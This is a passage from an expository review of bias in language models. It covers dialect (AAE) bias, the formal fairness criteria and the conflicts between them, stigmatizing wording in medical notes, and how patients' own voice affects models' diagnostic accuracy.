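Converting SAE into AAE with fixed rules avoids adding invented life stories, but the resulting text can still be unrealistic. De Timmerman and colleagues cite research by Lin and colleagues in which rule-based AAE lowered models' scores on reasoning tests much less than AAE written by people did. Training on rule-based text may therefore do little to prepare a model for real speakers.

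### When better data helps

Training data still matters. Dodge and colleagues found that a model trained on C4 favoured "Jewish" over "Arab" when it answered ambiguous questions, and that C4 used more positive language around "Jewish" (73.2% of the emotional words, compared with 65.7% around "Arab"). This gap was smaller in C4's *New York Times* articles and absent in those from Al Jazeera, so the choice of sources can change the associations in the training data. They did not show that the text caused the model's bias. The BabyLM experiment is stronger evidence of a cause because the researchers changed the training text.

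Small, targeted additions can also help. Sun and colleagues' 431 fine-tuning examples did so for "black" and "white". For broader biases, developers may need to start earlier. Yahia and colleagues found that overall bias stayed largely stable through the later stages of training, which suggests that balanced text would help most in pretraining.

To find out whether balance is enough for dialect, researchers could train four sets of models from scratch on equal amounts of text. The first would use ordinary web text, and the second would repeat some of that text's AAE to make the counts equal. The third would use new writing by AAE speakers to make the counts equal, and the fourth would also match the contexts. Each set would need several models because results can vary between training runs.

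The researchers would then use matched guise probing to compare how the models treat AAE and SAE speakers, including on topics and dialect features they hadn't deliberately balanced. If only the fourth set treated both groups alike, even after human feedback training, that would be good evidence that balanced contexts are enough for AAE. If the gap closed only for the topics and features on the researchers' list, the models would still be biased on those missing from it.

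## Fairness objectives: what the formulas require and what they miss

A fairness objective sets a mathematical condition on a model's outputs across groups, whereas balancing a dataset changes the text the model learns from. Developers can use the condition as a target in training or as a test afterwards. Researchers devised most of these conditions for systems that make one yes-or-no decision about each person, such as whether to grant a loan. The conditions can conflict even in these simple cases, and they are harder to apply to a model that reacts to dialect or a loaded word.

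### Four definitions

Suppose a housing company uses a model to predict which tenants will fall behind on their rent. The model gives each tenant a risk score, S, and the company flags those with high scores. We write Ŷ = 1 for a tenant the company flags, Y = 1 for a tenant who falls behind, and A for the tenant's group, which is 0 or 1. In the formulas, the vertical bar (|) means "given that".

Demographic parity requires the company to flag the same share of each group:

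P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out that a company could meet this condition by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the shares matched. It also rules out a perfect prediction whenever one group falls behind more often. They propose equalized odds instead:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

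Under equalized odds, the company must catch the same share of late payers in each group and wrongly flag the same share of reliable tenants.

Calibration requires a given score to mean the same risk in both groups:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 1), for every score s

Counterfactual fairness is about individuals. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define it as:

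P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a), for every prediction y and every other group a′

X is everything else the company knows about the tenant, and A←a′ means changing the tenant's group to a′ and working out what else would change as a result. The prediction must be the same as if the tenant had belonged to the other group.

### Why the conditions conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that equal error rates usually conflict with predictive parity, a relative of calibration that requires a flag to be right equally often in both groups. The argument uses an identity that holds for any group:

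FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of the group that falls behind.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged tenants who fall behind.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of late payers the company fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of reliable tenants it flags by mistake.

The identity follows from counting. The company correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group. It makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one, so multiplying the two gives the share of the group it wrongly flags. Dividing that by 1 − p, the share of the group who are reliable tenants, gives the false positive rate.

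Suppose there are 1,000 tenants in each group, with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants who fall behind | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
| Reliable tenants | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but a reliable tenant is four times as likely to be flagged in the group with the higher base rate. The company could make the false positive rates equal by flagging 160 reliable tenants in the other group instead of 40, but then half of that group's flags would be wrong.

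This conflict was behind a dispute over COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company that developed it, replied that the program satisfied predictive parity. Both were right, because the two groups reoffended at different rates. In the data Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a program with equal predictive values for both groups could not also have equal error rates.

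Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores. They considered three conditions: each score matches the actual risk within each group, people who fall behind have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who don't. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts every case perfectly. They can hold approximately only if the data are close to one of these cases. The theorem also applies to scores that people assign.

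Chouldechova's identity has one more exception. If every flag is correct, the false positive rate is zero in both groups, even if the company misses some late payers. But unflagged tenants would still be more likely to pay late in the group with the higher base rate.

Calibration can also conflict with treating dialects equally. Suppose the two groups in the table speak different dialects, and the model's only input is a complaint about the heating that, apart from its dialect, gives no information about the tenant's finances. A calibrated model would have to score the complaint 0.5 in one dialect and 0.2 in the other. A model that ignored dialect would give both versions the same score, so it would not be calibrated within each group. The formulas can't determine whether it is acceptable to judge a tenant by the average for people who write the same way, so the company has to decide.

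### Missing labels and missing outcomes

Measuring demographic parity, equalized odds or calibration requires knowing which group each person belongs to. Hardt and colleagues' correction method also requires this information for every decision, because it can apply a different threshold to each group, but a housing company, for example, is unlikely to have a record of its tenants' dialects.

Researchers can try to infer each writer's group. The tweets in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, for example, come from a collection in which African American accounts were identified from users' locations and networks. Errors in such labels can hide bias. If a model rates 30% of AAE writers and 10% of SAE writers as unreliable, but a fifth of the people in each inferred group belong to the other, a researcher will measure 26% and 14%, a gap of 12 points instead of 20. Errors can also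 exaggerate a gap if the classifier recognises only the people who use the most dialect features and the model judges those people most harshly.

Even with perfect information, a tester couldn't always assign a person to one group. Somebody may use many features of AAE with friends, a few in a message to the landlord and none in a job application. Much of the research avoids the middle of this range. Kondapally and colleagues, for example, used tweets from a set that earlier researchers had narrowed to those with 99.9% confidence of AAE authorship. To classify people in the middle, a tester has to choose a cut-off, and moving it can change the measured gap.

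Which dialect features a speaker uses matters, as well as how many. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, models preferred SAE continuations most strongly with sentence-level constructions, especially multiple negatives such as "ain't nobody". An average over all AAE speakers could therefore look acceptable while speakers who often use these constructions fare much worse.

Equalized odds and calibration also require a true outcome, but the recorded outcome may reflect prejudice. Kusner and colleagues give the example of arrest records, which depend partly on where the police patrol. If a housing company's staff are quicker to report late payments by tenants whose messages they dislike, a model that perfectly predicts the reports satisfies equalized odds but reproduces the staff's prejudice.

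Many uses of a chatbot have no outcome to record. If a tenant asks for help with a letter to the landlord, two letters that differ in every sentence may be equally useful. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, suggest comparing the advice, assumptions, supporting information and tone of the replies instead of their exact words. But they concede that no general formula can extract these from open-ended text, so their training method uses a reward model's score as a proxy.

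Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that these problems make guaranteeing fairness intractable for a general-purpose model. A lender can check its error rates for its own applicants, but a chatbot has no single task or population of users. Removing information about groups isn't practical either, because such information appears throughout ordinary text and is sometimes needed. A person's gender, for example, may be irrelevant to a loan but essential to a medical question. Their argument is conceptual, as they acknowledge, and concerns models in general, so it doesn't rule out testing one model on one company's complaints.

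### When averages hide unequal treatment

A model can meet group fairness conditions and still treat similar people differently. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, explain how this could happen with equalized odds. If two groups appear in entirely different contexts in the test data, a model could classify every test text correctly, yet give wrong answers if the groups were swapped. A model can also fail equalized odds while giving both versions of every text the same answer, because those answers may be accurate for only one group.

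Averages over matched pairs have a similar weakness. If a model rates the AAE version one point lower in half the pairs and one point higher in the other half, the average difference is zero. Kondapally and colleagues therefore also report the counterfactual fairness gap, which ignores the direction of each difference:

CF gap = (1/N) × the sum over all N pairs of |score for SAE version − score for AAE version|

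In this example, the gap is one point before any rescaling. The measure also counts random variation as unfairness. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gaps when it rated tweets separately, but it was also the least consistent of the three models. Depending on the trait and dialect, it gave a stable rating across five runs for 5% to 27% of tweets, compared with 37% to 71% for DeepSeek-V3. Some of Llama's gap is probably noise. Rating the same tweet twice and measuring the difference would show how much.

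### The same message in another dialect

Of the four conditions, counterfactual fairness is the closest to a minimal pair. Garg and colleagues adapted it to text by requiring that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

where f is the model's score, x is a text, x′ is a version that refers to a different group, and ε is the largest difference the tester will accept. One model they examined gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. A tester can identify the problem from these two sentences, without any data on outcomes or base rates.

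Swapping words is much simpler than what Kusner and colleagues proposed. Their definition needs a causal model, a set of assumptions about what affects what. In one of their examples, aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People of a certain race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars will overcharge this group even if it never considers race. To treat them fairly, it has to estimate how aggressively each person drives, taking into account that a red car is weaker evidence of aggression in that group.

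It isn't obvious what the counterfactual to a tenant's complaint should be. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) stresses that somebody must first choose which alternative worlds to consider and how to judge which are closest to our own. We could imagine the tenant sending the same message in SAE, or we could imagine that he had grown up speaking SAE, in which case he might have lived elsewhere and had a different complaint. Anthis and colleagues similarly criticize tests that only convert SAE into AAE, because realistic counterfactuals would differ in more than writing style.

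Changing only the dialect of a text is still the right test for whether a model penalises the dialect itself, but it will miss bias that works through topic. A model could give both versions of every text the same score and still give lower scores to people who mention a historically Black college or a particular neighbourhood.

The test also depends on whether the two versions mean the same thing. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports that models gave the AAE and SAE versions of a tweet different sentiment labels in 15% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model. Some of these differences might come from bad translations. To check, the researchers had the same translator model turn each SAE version back into AAE. They then counted only tweets for which the model under test gave the original and the back-translation the same label, and for which native speakers had judged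 the back-translation natural:

cDGI = P(AAE label = SAE label | AAE label = back-translation label)

For Gemma 3, agreement between the dialects was 84.9% without this restriction and 86.6% with it, a difference within the margin of error. Bad translations therefore don't seem to explain most of its inconsistency. The check could miss a translation that loses a shade of meaning if the back-translation happens to restore it. In 91.3% of cases, the native speakers who checked a sample of the tweets all agreed on whether the meaning matched.

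When a word is swapped for one with a different connotation, a model's answer should sometimes change. Garg and colleagues call such cases asymmetric counterfactuals. "That's so gay" is often an insult and "That's so straight" usually isn't, so a toxicity filter should not score them equally. Replacing "refused" with "did not receive" raises the same problem, because it removes a fact as well as a judgement.

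A faulty pair does more damage in training, where it teaches the model to ignore a real difference, than in testing, where it produces a false alarm that a person can investigate. If a developer paired "The heat be going off at night" with "The heat went off last night" and required equal answers, the model would learn to treat a recurring fault as one that happened once.

Demir and colleagues deal with this by labelling pairs before training. Of their 2,582 pairs of prompts, which differed only in a stated race or gender, 1,737 called for the same response, 379 called for different ones and 466 could reasonably go either way. They labelled the pairs with a language model, following a policy they had developed with experts, and acknowledge that people could dispute the policy. A request for cooking instructions is an easy case, but advice before a blind date is harder, and they put it in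 the "either way" group.

### Training on matched pairs

Kondapally and colleagues used counterfactual fairness as a training target when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to rate AAE tweets the same as their SAE versions. The training set had 1,376 examples and the test set 173.

The effect size fell for six of the 12 traits when the model rated tweets separately, but when it rated both versions side by side, the effect size fell for only four traits and rose for the other eight. One likely reason is that the training target was for tweets rated separately. A model can learn what score to give a single tweet without learning to ignore the contrast between two versions.

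Refusals make the results hard to interpret. Before fine-tuning, Llama refused to rate 42% of the AAE tweets and 39% of the SAE tweets when they were presented separately. Afterwards it refused about 5% and 3%. The analysis excluded refusals, so the scores before and after fine-tuning may cover rather different tweets.

The effect size, Cohen's d, can also rise when the gap shrinks, because it is the average difference between the two versions divided by the standard deviation of the differences. If the average fell from 0.4 to 0.3 while the standard deviation fell from 0.8 to 0.4, d would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. Fine-tuning might well make ratings more uniform, so some of the apparent setbacks could be gaps that became smaller but more consistent.

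The choice of target matters too. Kondapally and colleagues used the SAE ratings as the target because they were less negative, and they say they don't mean to treat SAE as the standard. They also warn that matching the scores could be superficial. A model might learn to give a tweet the target score and still associate AAE with laziness when it writes a reference.

The experiment by Demir and colleagues covers open-ended writing, but only for named groups. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on conversations that didn't mention people. They then trained it to write responses that a reward model scored highly, which made the responses more helpful but widened the differences between groups.

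The reward model was part of the cause. It scored the same response higher when the prompt contained "white" instead of "black" in 69% of comparisons, and "male" instead of "female" in 74%. A constant preference like this doesn't affect the training, which compares only responses to the same prompt. But the reward model also scored responses slightly higher when they were paired with the prompt they were written for, so the training encouraged the model to tailor its responses to race and gender.

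To counter this, the researchers compared both sets of responses under one prompt. For a prompt about a woman, they took the responses to the matching prompt about a man, changed "he" to "she" and so on, and calculated:

gap = average reward for responses written for the woman − average reward for the altered responses written for the man

They did the same under the man's prompt and penalised the squares of both gaps. Of the four methods they tried, this one scored best in open-ended writing. All four slowed the growth of bias but did not prevent it.

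Equal average rewards don't guarantee equal treatment, since a warm, vague response could earn the same reward as a blunt, useful one. The language models that judged the responses might have missed such differences because they scored each response separately. The method also relies on fixed rules for swapping words such as "he" and "she", and the attempts to balance datasets showed that no such rules exist for dialect.

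### What an imperfect measure is good for

People who defend fairness objectives can accept most of these criticisms and still reply that an imperfect measure turns a vague complaint into a claim that others can check. Hardt and colleagues point out that their test needs only the predictions, the outcomes and people's groups, so outsiders can apply it to a system whose workings are secret. ProPublica challenged COMPAS in much this way. Northpointe then had to say which standard of fairness its product did meet, and the dispute shifted to which errors matter most. Chouldechova emphasises that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. The formula can't determine which standard to use, but it does show the trade-offs of each.

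This reply is more convincing when the formulas are used as tests than when they are used as training targets. A company can satisfy demographic parity and equalized odds by flagging nobody, and a model can satisfy counterfactual fairness by giving every tweet a score of 3. Equalized odds also permits levelling down, closing a gap by making results worse for the better-served group. Testers should therefore report the model's accuracy for each group as well as the gap between groups.

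A model can also improve on the measure without improving elsewhere. Demir and colleagues tried several methods, one of which pushed the model to predict the same next word whichever group the prompt named. This method did well on tests with fixed answers but much less well in open-ended writing, where the model inserted remarks about race or gender into otherwise similar responses. A developer who saw a good score on a fixed-answer test would have had little reason to look for these remarks.

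A failed test is more informative, provided the pairs are sound and the difference is larger than the model's random variation. If a housing company runs its tenants' complaints through its own prompt in both dialects and the AAE versions consistently score lower, it has found a problem it can act on, even if it can't say what a fair score would be.

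## Medical evidence: the wording of notes and the voice of patients

The wording of a medical note can change how the next doctor treats the patient. In 2018, Goddu and colleagues randomly assigned 413 medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training) to read one of two notes about a fictional man in hospital. He had sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain. The neutral note recorded that he "still has 10/10 pain". The other described him as "insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" and mentioned that he had been out with friends at a McDonald's.

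Residents who read the harsher note chose less intensive pain treatment, averaging 4.7 on a scale from 2 to 7, compared with 5.3 for those who read the neutral one. Students and residents who read the harsher note also thought less of the patient (20.3 compared with 25.1, on a scale from 7 to 35). Many could identify loaded phrases when the researchers asked about the note afterwards, so being able to recognise such wording doesn't always stop it from influencing readers.

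Stigmatizing language is wording in a medical record that doubts, blames or belittles the patient. Hospitals are now trying out language models that summarise notes and suggest treatments. A model that has learned the connotations of "insists" from human writing might respond to a note much as the residents did.

### How common stigmatizing language is

Estimates of how often medical notes contain stigmatizing language vary widely. Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou (2022), in *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, found it in 1 of 40 hospital admission notes, and in 1 of 15 notes about patients with diabetes. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a large study that found it in 42.8% to 59.1% of notes, depending on their type.

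Much of the difference probably comes from the definition. Himmelstein and colleagues searched for well-documented words and phrases about three conditions, and think they underestimated the total. A definition that includes tone and implied judgement will catch far more, including some wording that other readers would consider neutral.

Himmelstein and colleagues also found this language more often in notes about Black patients than in notes about White patients. Medical Economics' *Study clinicians more often question credibility of Black patients in medical notes* describes a Johns Hopkins analysis of 13 million notes written between 2016 and 2023, which found that clinicians were more likely to express doubt about Black patients' sincerity or competence, using words such as "claims" and "insists". A model that ignored race but reacted to those words could therefore still give Black patients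 worse advice on average.

### Adding doubt, blame and contempt to a note

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, adapted Goddu and colleagues' experiment for language models. Clinical experts wrote a neutral vignette, a short written patient case used as a test item, for each of four conditions: sickle cell disease, obesity with knee pain, cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) and fibromyalgia, which causes widespread pain without showing up in blood tests or scans. They then prepared up to 21 stigmatizing changes to each vignette, seven each of doubt, blame and "maligning", which means describing the patient in a degrading or stereotyped way. These are some examples:

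| Type | Neutral wording | Stigmatizing wording |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "still has 10/10 pain" | "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" |
| Blame | "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" | "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" |
| Maligning | "based on his own research, he believes he may have fibromyalgia" | "based on a Google search, he has decided he has fibromyalgia" |

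Each vignette had 15 versions. One was neutral, nine contained 1, 4 or 7 changes of a single type, and five contained 1, 4, 7, 14 or 21 changes drawn from all three types. The researchers also varied the patient's name, age, gender and race to create 128 patients for every version. The sickle cell patients were all Black, so the researchers varied sexual orientation instead of race in that vignette. This made 1,920 prompts per model and condition, or 69,120 across all nine models and all conditions. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1.

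For each prompt, the model chose one of four treatment plans. The least intensive plan scored 0, the two middle ones 50 and the most intensive 100. All nine models tended to recommend less care when the note contained stigmatizing language. One stigmatizing sentence made a statistically significant difference, and the effect grew as the researchers added more.

Notes that expressed doubt about patients reduced treatment more than notes that blamed or maligned them. The reduction was largest for fibromyalgia patients. Huang and colleagues suggest this may be because a model has few objective findings to weigh against the doctor's doubts. Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 were the most affected and GLM-5.0 the least. Some models barely changed their decisions for some conditions, so the result for "all nine" models describes an overall tendency.

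A single sentence can have a statistically significant effect even if it doesn't change the treatment for most patients, because with 128 nearly identical patients per version, a small shift can pass a significance test. All of those patients come from the same four stories, so the results are stronger evidence about these stories than about medical notes in general.

In the same prompts, stigmatizing language affected treatment far more than the patient's name, age, gender, race or sexual orientation did. Wording still affected models that had become fairly even-handed about stated identity. The size of the difference depends partly on the amount of stigmatizing language, since a note with 21 loaded phrases differs much more from the neutral version than one that changes only the patient's identity.

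A large effect of wording can also produce a small gap between groups. In an invented example, clinicians express doubt in 10% of notes about Black patients and 6% of notes about White patients, and a model lowers its treatment score by 15 points for every patient whose note expresses doubt. The average gap between the groups is then only 0.6 points, which a test of group averages could easily miss.

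### Did the clinical facts stay the same?

Vital signs and laboratory results were identical in each pair of notes, and Huang and colleagues conclude that only the wording could have changed the decisions. The notes in their appendix don't fully support this, because some of the changes alter the facts.

The neutral sickle cell note gives how many pain crises the man has each year, while the stigmatizing one says only that he is "in our ED frequently". The neutral note says he had trouble travelling and couldn't get his last refill of hydroxyurea, a drug that helps prevent crises. The stigmatizing note calls him "poorly compliant" with it and adds that he has been swearing at a nurse. In the knee pain vignette, a movement test "limited by discomfort" becomes "poor effort", which is a different finding. The neutral notes sometimes favor the patient, as when the fibromyalgia patient is "understandably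 frustrated".

The expressions of doubt mostly swap one verb for another, so they change fewer facts, but they can change attribution as well as connotation. In one neutral note, the patient's symptoms "have not improved", which is a statement of fact. In the stigmatizing version, he "claims" that they haven't, which both attributes the statement to him and casts doubt on it. A third version, in which he "reports" no improvement, would separate the two effects, since it would differ from "claims" only in connotation and from the plain statement only in attribution.

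These problems probably don't explain the whole result. In many pairs, such as the one about the pain score, the facts are the same and only the attitude differs. Expressions of doubt also had the largest effect on treatment, even though they changed the facts least. So connotation seems to account for a good part of the effect, but the experiment can't show how much.

### Is more care better care?

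This scoring counts more intervention as better advice. For the man with knee pain, a model scores 0 for continuing the current plan, 50 for recommending either an MRI scan or a referral to a surgeon, and 100 for recommending both. But his knee is not noticeably swollen, and he hasn't yet tried the water-based exercise his doctor recommended, so continuing with simpler treatments could be the better choice. A lower score would then mean better advice.

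The assumption is easier to defend for sickle cell disease, because doctors often undertreat the pain and this patient already takes strong opioids every day. But the top-scoring option gives four times as much hydromorphone as one of the middle options, and according to the note he is asleep but easy to wake, which a careful doctor would consider before giving him more.

The finding that wording changes decisions doesn't depend on the scoring. Whatever the right treatment is, it shouldn't depend on whether a colleague wrote "insists". But the scoring can't establish that the patients got worse care. To test that, researchers could have a panel of doctors choose a treatment from the neutral note, then count how often stigmatizing language moved a model away from the panel's choice.

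An average score also hides which decisions changed. Suppose a model chooses the top option for 60 of 100 patients and a middle option for the other 40, which gives a score of 80. If the score falls to 60, the model may now be choosing the top option for 40 patients, the middle for 40 and the bottom for 20. It could also be choosing the top option for 20 patients and the middle for 80, which would be much less worrying because nobody gets the bottom option.

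The models also completed a questionnaire designed for clinicians, which included how much they liked the patient and how likely the patient was to exaggerate discomfort. Stigmatizing language lowered the scores in every model and condition, more consistently than it reduced the treatment the models recommended. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that a model's internal representation of the patient gets worse even when its advice does not. But the questionnaire answers are also model output, not a direct measure of that representation. Some of the questions also require predictions, and a note that mentions frequent overuse of oxycodone is evidence about whether the patient is likely to misuse drugs.

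### Judgemental words that models add

Models can introduce stigmatizing language as well as react to it. Yang, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran 107 models on 35 tasks that used real clinical data, then searched the models' written reasoning for judgemental or stereotyping terms. Yesil Science's *Large Language Models Generate Stigmatizing Language During Reasoning Over Real-World Clinical Data* (2026) reports that such terms appeared in 84% of the 3,745 combinations of model and task. In about 20% of them, the model's reasoning contained more of this language than the original notes.

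Average rates were only around 2%, so the 84% figure overstates how pervasive the problem is. If 2% of a model's responses contained a stigmatizing term, a task with 100 responses would have at least one about 87% of the time. The rate was higher for reasoning models (2.35%) than for others (1.70%), but reasoning models also tend to write more, which gives them more chances to use such a term.

Models with higher rates of stigmatizing language were somewhat less accurate (a correlation of −0.304). Yesil Science interprets this as an effect of the biased language, but weaker models may be more prone to both stigmatizing language and wrong answers. Changing the prompt reduced the rate by up to 92% without making the answers less accurate. This would help keep stigmatizing language out of notes that a model drafts, but it doesn't show that the model's decisions became less sensitive to such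 language in the notes it reads.

A model might also apply a judgemental word to a patient because of the patient's group. Jia and colleagues applied Bai and colleagues' Word Association Test to medical words. When ChatGPT-4o had to divide words such as "compliant" and "non-compliant" between Caucasian and African American patients, it scored 0.997, which is almost completely stereotyped. In a decision task, it wrote profiles of a White patient and a Black patient, then chose which was "adherent" and which was "resistant". In one example, it justified calling the Black patient resistant by saying he had expressed distrust, though nothing in the prompt suggested this.

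The strength of an association was a poor predictor of bias in decisions. Socioeconomic status had one of the strongest average associations (0.56) but the weakest bias in decisions (0.12, on a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 is completely stereotyped). Religion had a weak association (0.18) and the strongest bias in decisions (0.40).

According to the paper's abstract, stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices, but the regression results show the opposite. For gender, the odds ratio was 0.055, meaning that each one-point rise in association was linked to nearly 95% lower odds of a stereotyped decision. Jia and colleagues suggest that strong associations trigger the models' safety training. Another possible explanation is that they coded one of the variables backwards. Reversing it would give an odds ratio of about 18, which fits their description of stereotypes passing directly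 into clinical advice. As it stands, the study is weak evidence for a link in either direction.

Jia and colleagues also tried two remedies for bias in the word associations. Instructing GPT-4o to be fair lowered its average score by 0.26. Having GPT-4o review DeepSeek-V3's answers lowered DeepSeek's average score by 0.47. However, GPT-4o could see in each word list how DeepSeek had treated both groups, a comparison it would not have in a hospital.

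### The same illness in the patient's words

Patients increasingly describe their symptoms directly to models, and they don't write like doctors. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) found that typos and colourful language changed models' recommendations about how urgently a patient needed care. Neither is a good reason to change the advice unless it reveals something about the patient's condition.

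In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) tested whole accounts instead of surface features. They took 1,000 questions from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing exam questions, and had a Gemini model retell each one in three voices. The clinical voice was a doctor's summary. In the socioeconomic voice, patients described their illness along with worries about money and work, and in the cultural voice they talked about family, tradition and the body in metaphors. They used a second prompt to check that every original fact was still there, and three doctors who read 300 of the retellings found no facts missing or altered.

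Twelve open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters answered the questions. Their average accuracy was 63.5% in the clinical voice, 54.6% in the socioeconomic voice and 53.1% in the cultural voice. On average, they gave 26% more wrong answers in the two patient voices than in the clinical voice. Every model did worse with both patient voices. The gap was no smaller for larger models, though 12 models are too few to detect a modest trend.

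In one case, a 53-year-old shopkeeper has become rude and suspicious and struggles to find words. The correct answer is Pick's disease, a dementia that affects behaviour and language. He has no hallucinations, which counts against another option, Lewy body dementia. In the clinical version he denies having them, and in the cultural version he says "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Eight of 11 models chose Pick's disease from the clinical version, but eight chose Lewy body dementia from the cultural one. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models mistook the metaphor for a symptom.

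That can't be the whole explanation, because the models gave exactly the same spread of answers to the socioeconomic version. In that version, the man says only that he "ain't seeing things", and the text ends with the full original exam question. The clinical version may have been easier to diagnose because it describes the man's rudeness to customers as "social disinhibition", a textbook sign of this kind of dementia, and leaves out the forgetfulness mentioned in the original question.

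If this is common, some of the gap arises because the clinical wording helps the models, not because they have difficulty with the patient's words. Testing the models on the original exam questions as well would show how much of the gap this explains.

### Other explanations for the gap

The patients' versions differed from the clinical ones in more than voice. They were over twice as long, usually added a detail that might matter medically, such as a home remedy, and often didn't give the patient's age as a number. Singh and colleagues therefore measured the gap again on subsets of questions where these differences were smaller:

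| Questions included | Number | Gap in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 1,000 | 9.6 |
| At most one medically relevant addition in each patient version | 344 | 9.4 |
| Age given as a number in both patient versions | 299 | 8.5 |
| Both of these restrictions | 106 | 6.5 |
| Socioeconomic version also contains the original question | 84 | 6.8 |

(The last row compares only the socioeconomic and clinical voices.) The gap was also about the same for shorter and longer retellings. Missing ages explain a small part of it, and the other differences seem to explain little. The gap may be smaller in the most closely matched questions, but there are only 106 of them, so the confidence interval is wide (2.6 to 10.5 points).

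The last row shows that models can do worse even when given every sentence of the original question. Singh and colleagues call this suggestive, because these 84 questions are not a random sample. The result also depends on comparing performance with the clinical retelling, which may be easier than the original.

The researchers do not claim that voice alone causes the gap. Gemini wrote the clinical versions at a low temperature, which makes its output more predictable, and the patients' versions at a high one. The clinical versions are also in the third person, while the patients' versions are in the first. A better control would be a plain first-person account written at the same temperature and to the same length as the patients' versions.

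The voices also don't represent real communities. In the cultural version, the shopkeeper says that words "hide from my tongue like shy birds in a thicket", and few patients talk like that. The doctors rated the cultural voice 4.19 out of 5 for realism, compared with 4.89 for the clinical one, but they hardly agreed with one another.

The experiments on stigmatizing language test whether a model is biased against the patient, but this one doesn't. A wrong diagnosis here looks more like a comprehension error, as when a model misinterprets the habitual "be". Such errors are still a serious harm if they mainly affect patients whose language is least like a textbook's.

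### Rewriting the account first

If models do best with clinical prose, one remedy is to convert the patient's account into it before asking for a diagnosis. Singh and colleagues told each model to rewrite the account as a short clinical vignette that kept every symptom, number, medicine and test result, left out money worries, emotions and metaphors, and added nothing. The same model then answered from the vignette without seeing the original.

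They compared this with other methods, including one in which the model extracted the facts into a form with fixed fields. The table leaves out one medical model that couldn't produce usable rewrites. The "patient voices" column averages the socioeconomic and cultural voices.

| Method | Clinical voice | Patient voices | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 |
| Reason step by step | 67.6% | 58.6% | 9.0 |
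| Instruction to ignore the patient's style | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 |
| Rewrite first | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 |
| Extract facts into a form | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 |
| Form plus reasoning and medical tools | 53.5% | 49.5% | 4.0 |

Rewriting halved the gap and made the models more accurate with patients' accounts. Step-by-step reasoning raised that accuracy by the same amount, from 54.7% to 58.6%, but the gap stayed wide because accuracy on the clinical voice also improved. A patient would therefore be equally likely to get the right diagnosis with either method. Singh and colleagues didn't test the two methods together, but they recommend it as a next step.

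A smaller gap isn't always an improvement. The form reduced the gap almost exactly as much as rewriting did, but it did so by lowering accuracy in every voice, most of all in the clinical one. Out of 1,000 patients speaking in their own voice, the form would lead to about 32 more wrong answers than asking the model directly, while rewriting would lead to 39 fewer. A developer who looked only at the gap would have chosen the version with reasoning and medical tools, which had the smallest gap in the table but also the lowest accuracy.

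The form did badly because it lost information. It kept 72% to 80% of the facts, depending on the voice, while the rewrites kept 81% to 96%. It had no field for home remedies or for exposures, such as contact with a chemical or an infection, so a better form might do well. Telling the model to ignore the patient's style also narrowed the gap slightly by lowering accuracy for clinical accounts, while accuracy for patients' accounts stayed almost unchanged.

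Rewriting can also introduce errors. About a third of the rewritten patient accounts stated an age that the patient hadn't given, typically off by eight years. Between 19% and 29%, depending on the voice, contained a dose, vital sign or test result that wasn't in the original account. Each medically relevant invented detail lowered the chance of a correct answer by about one percentage point. Singh and colleagues recommend letting the clinician see the original account and warn that a rewrite must not replace the patient's words in the record.

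Part of the benefit came from the exam's own wording of the final question, which the model received after the rewrite. A model that answered directly often had only the patient's version. When the patients' accounts already contained the exact question, rewriting still reduced the gap, but by 3.3 points instead of 5.6.

### Why rewriting did worse on doctors' notes

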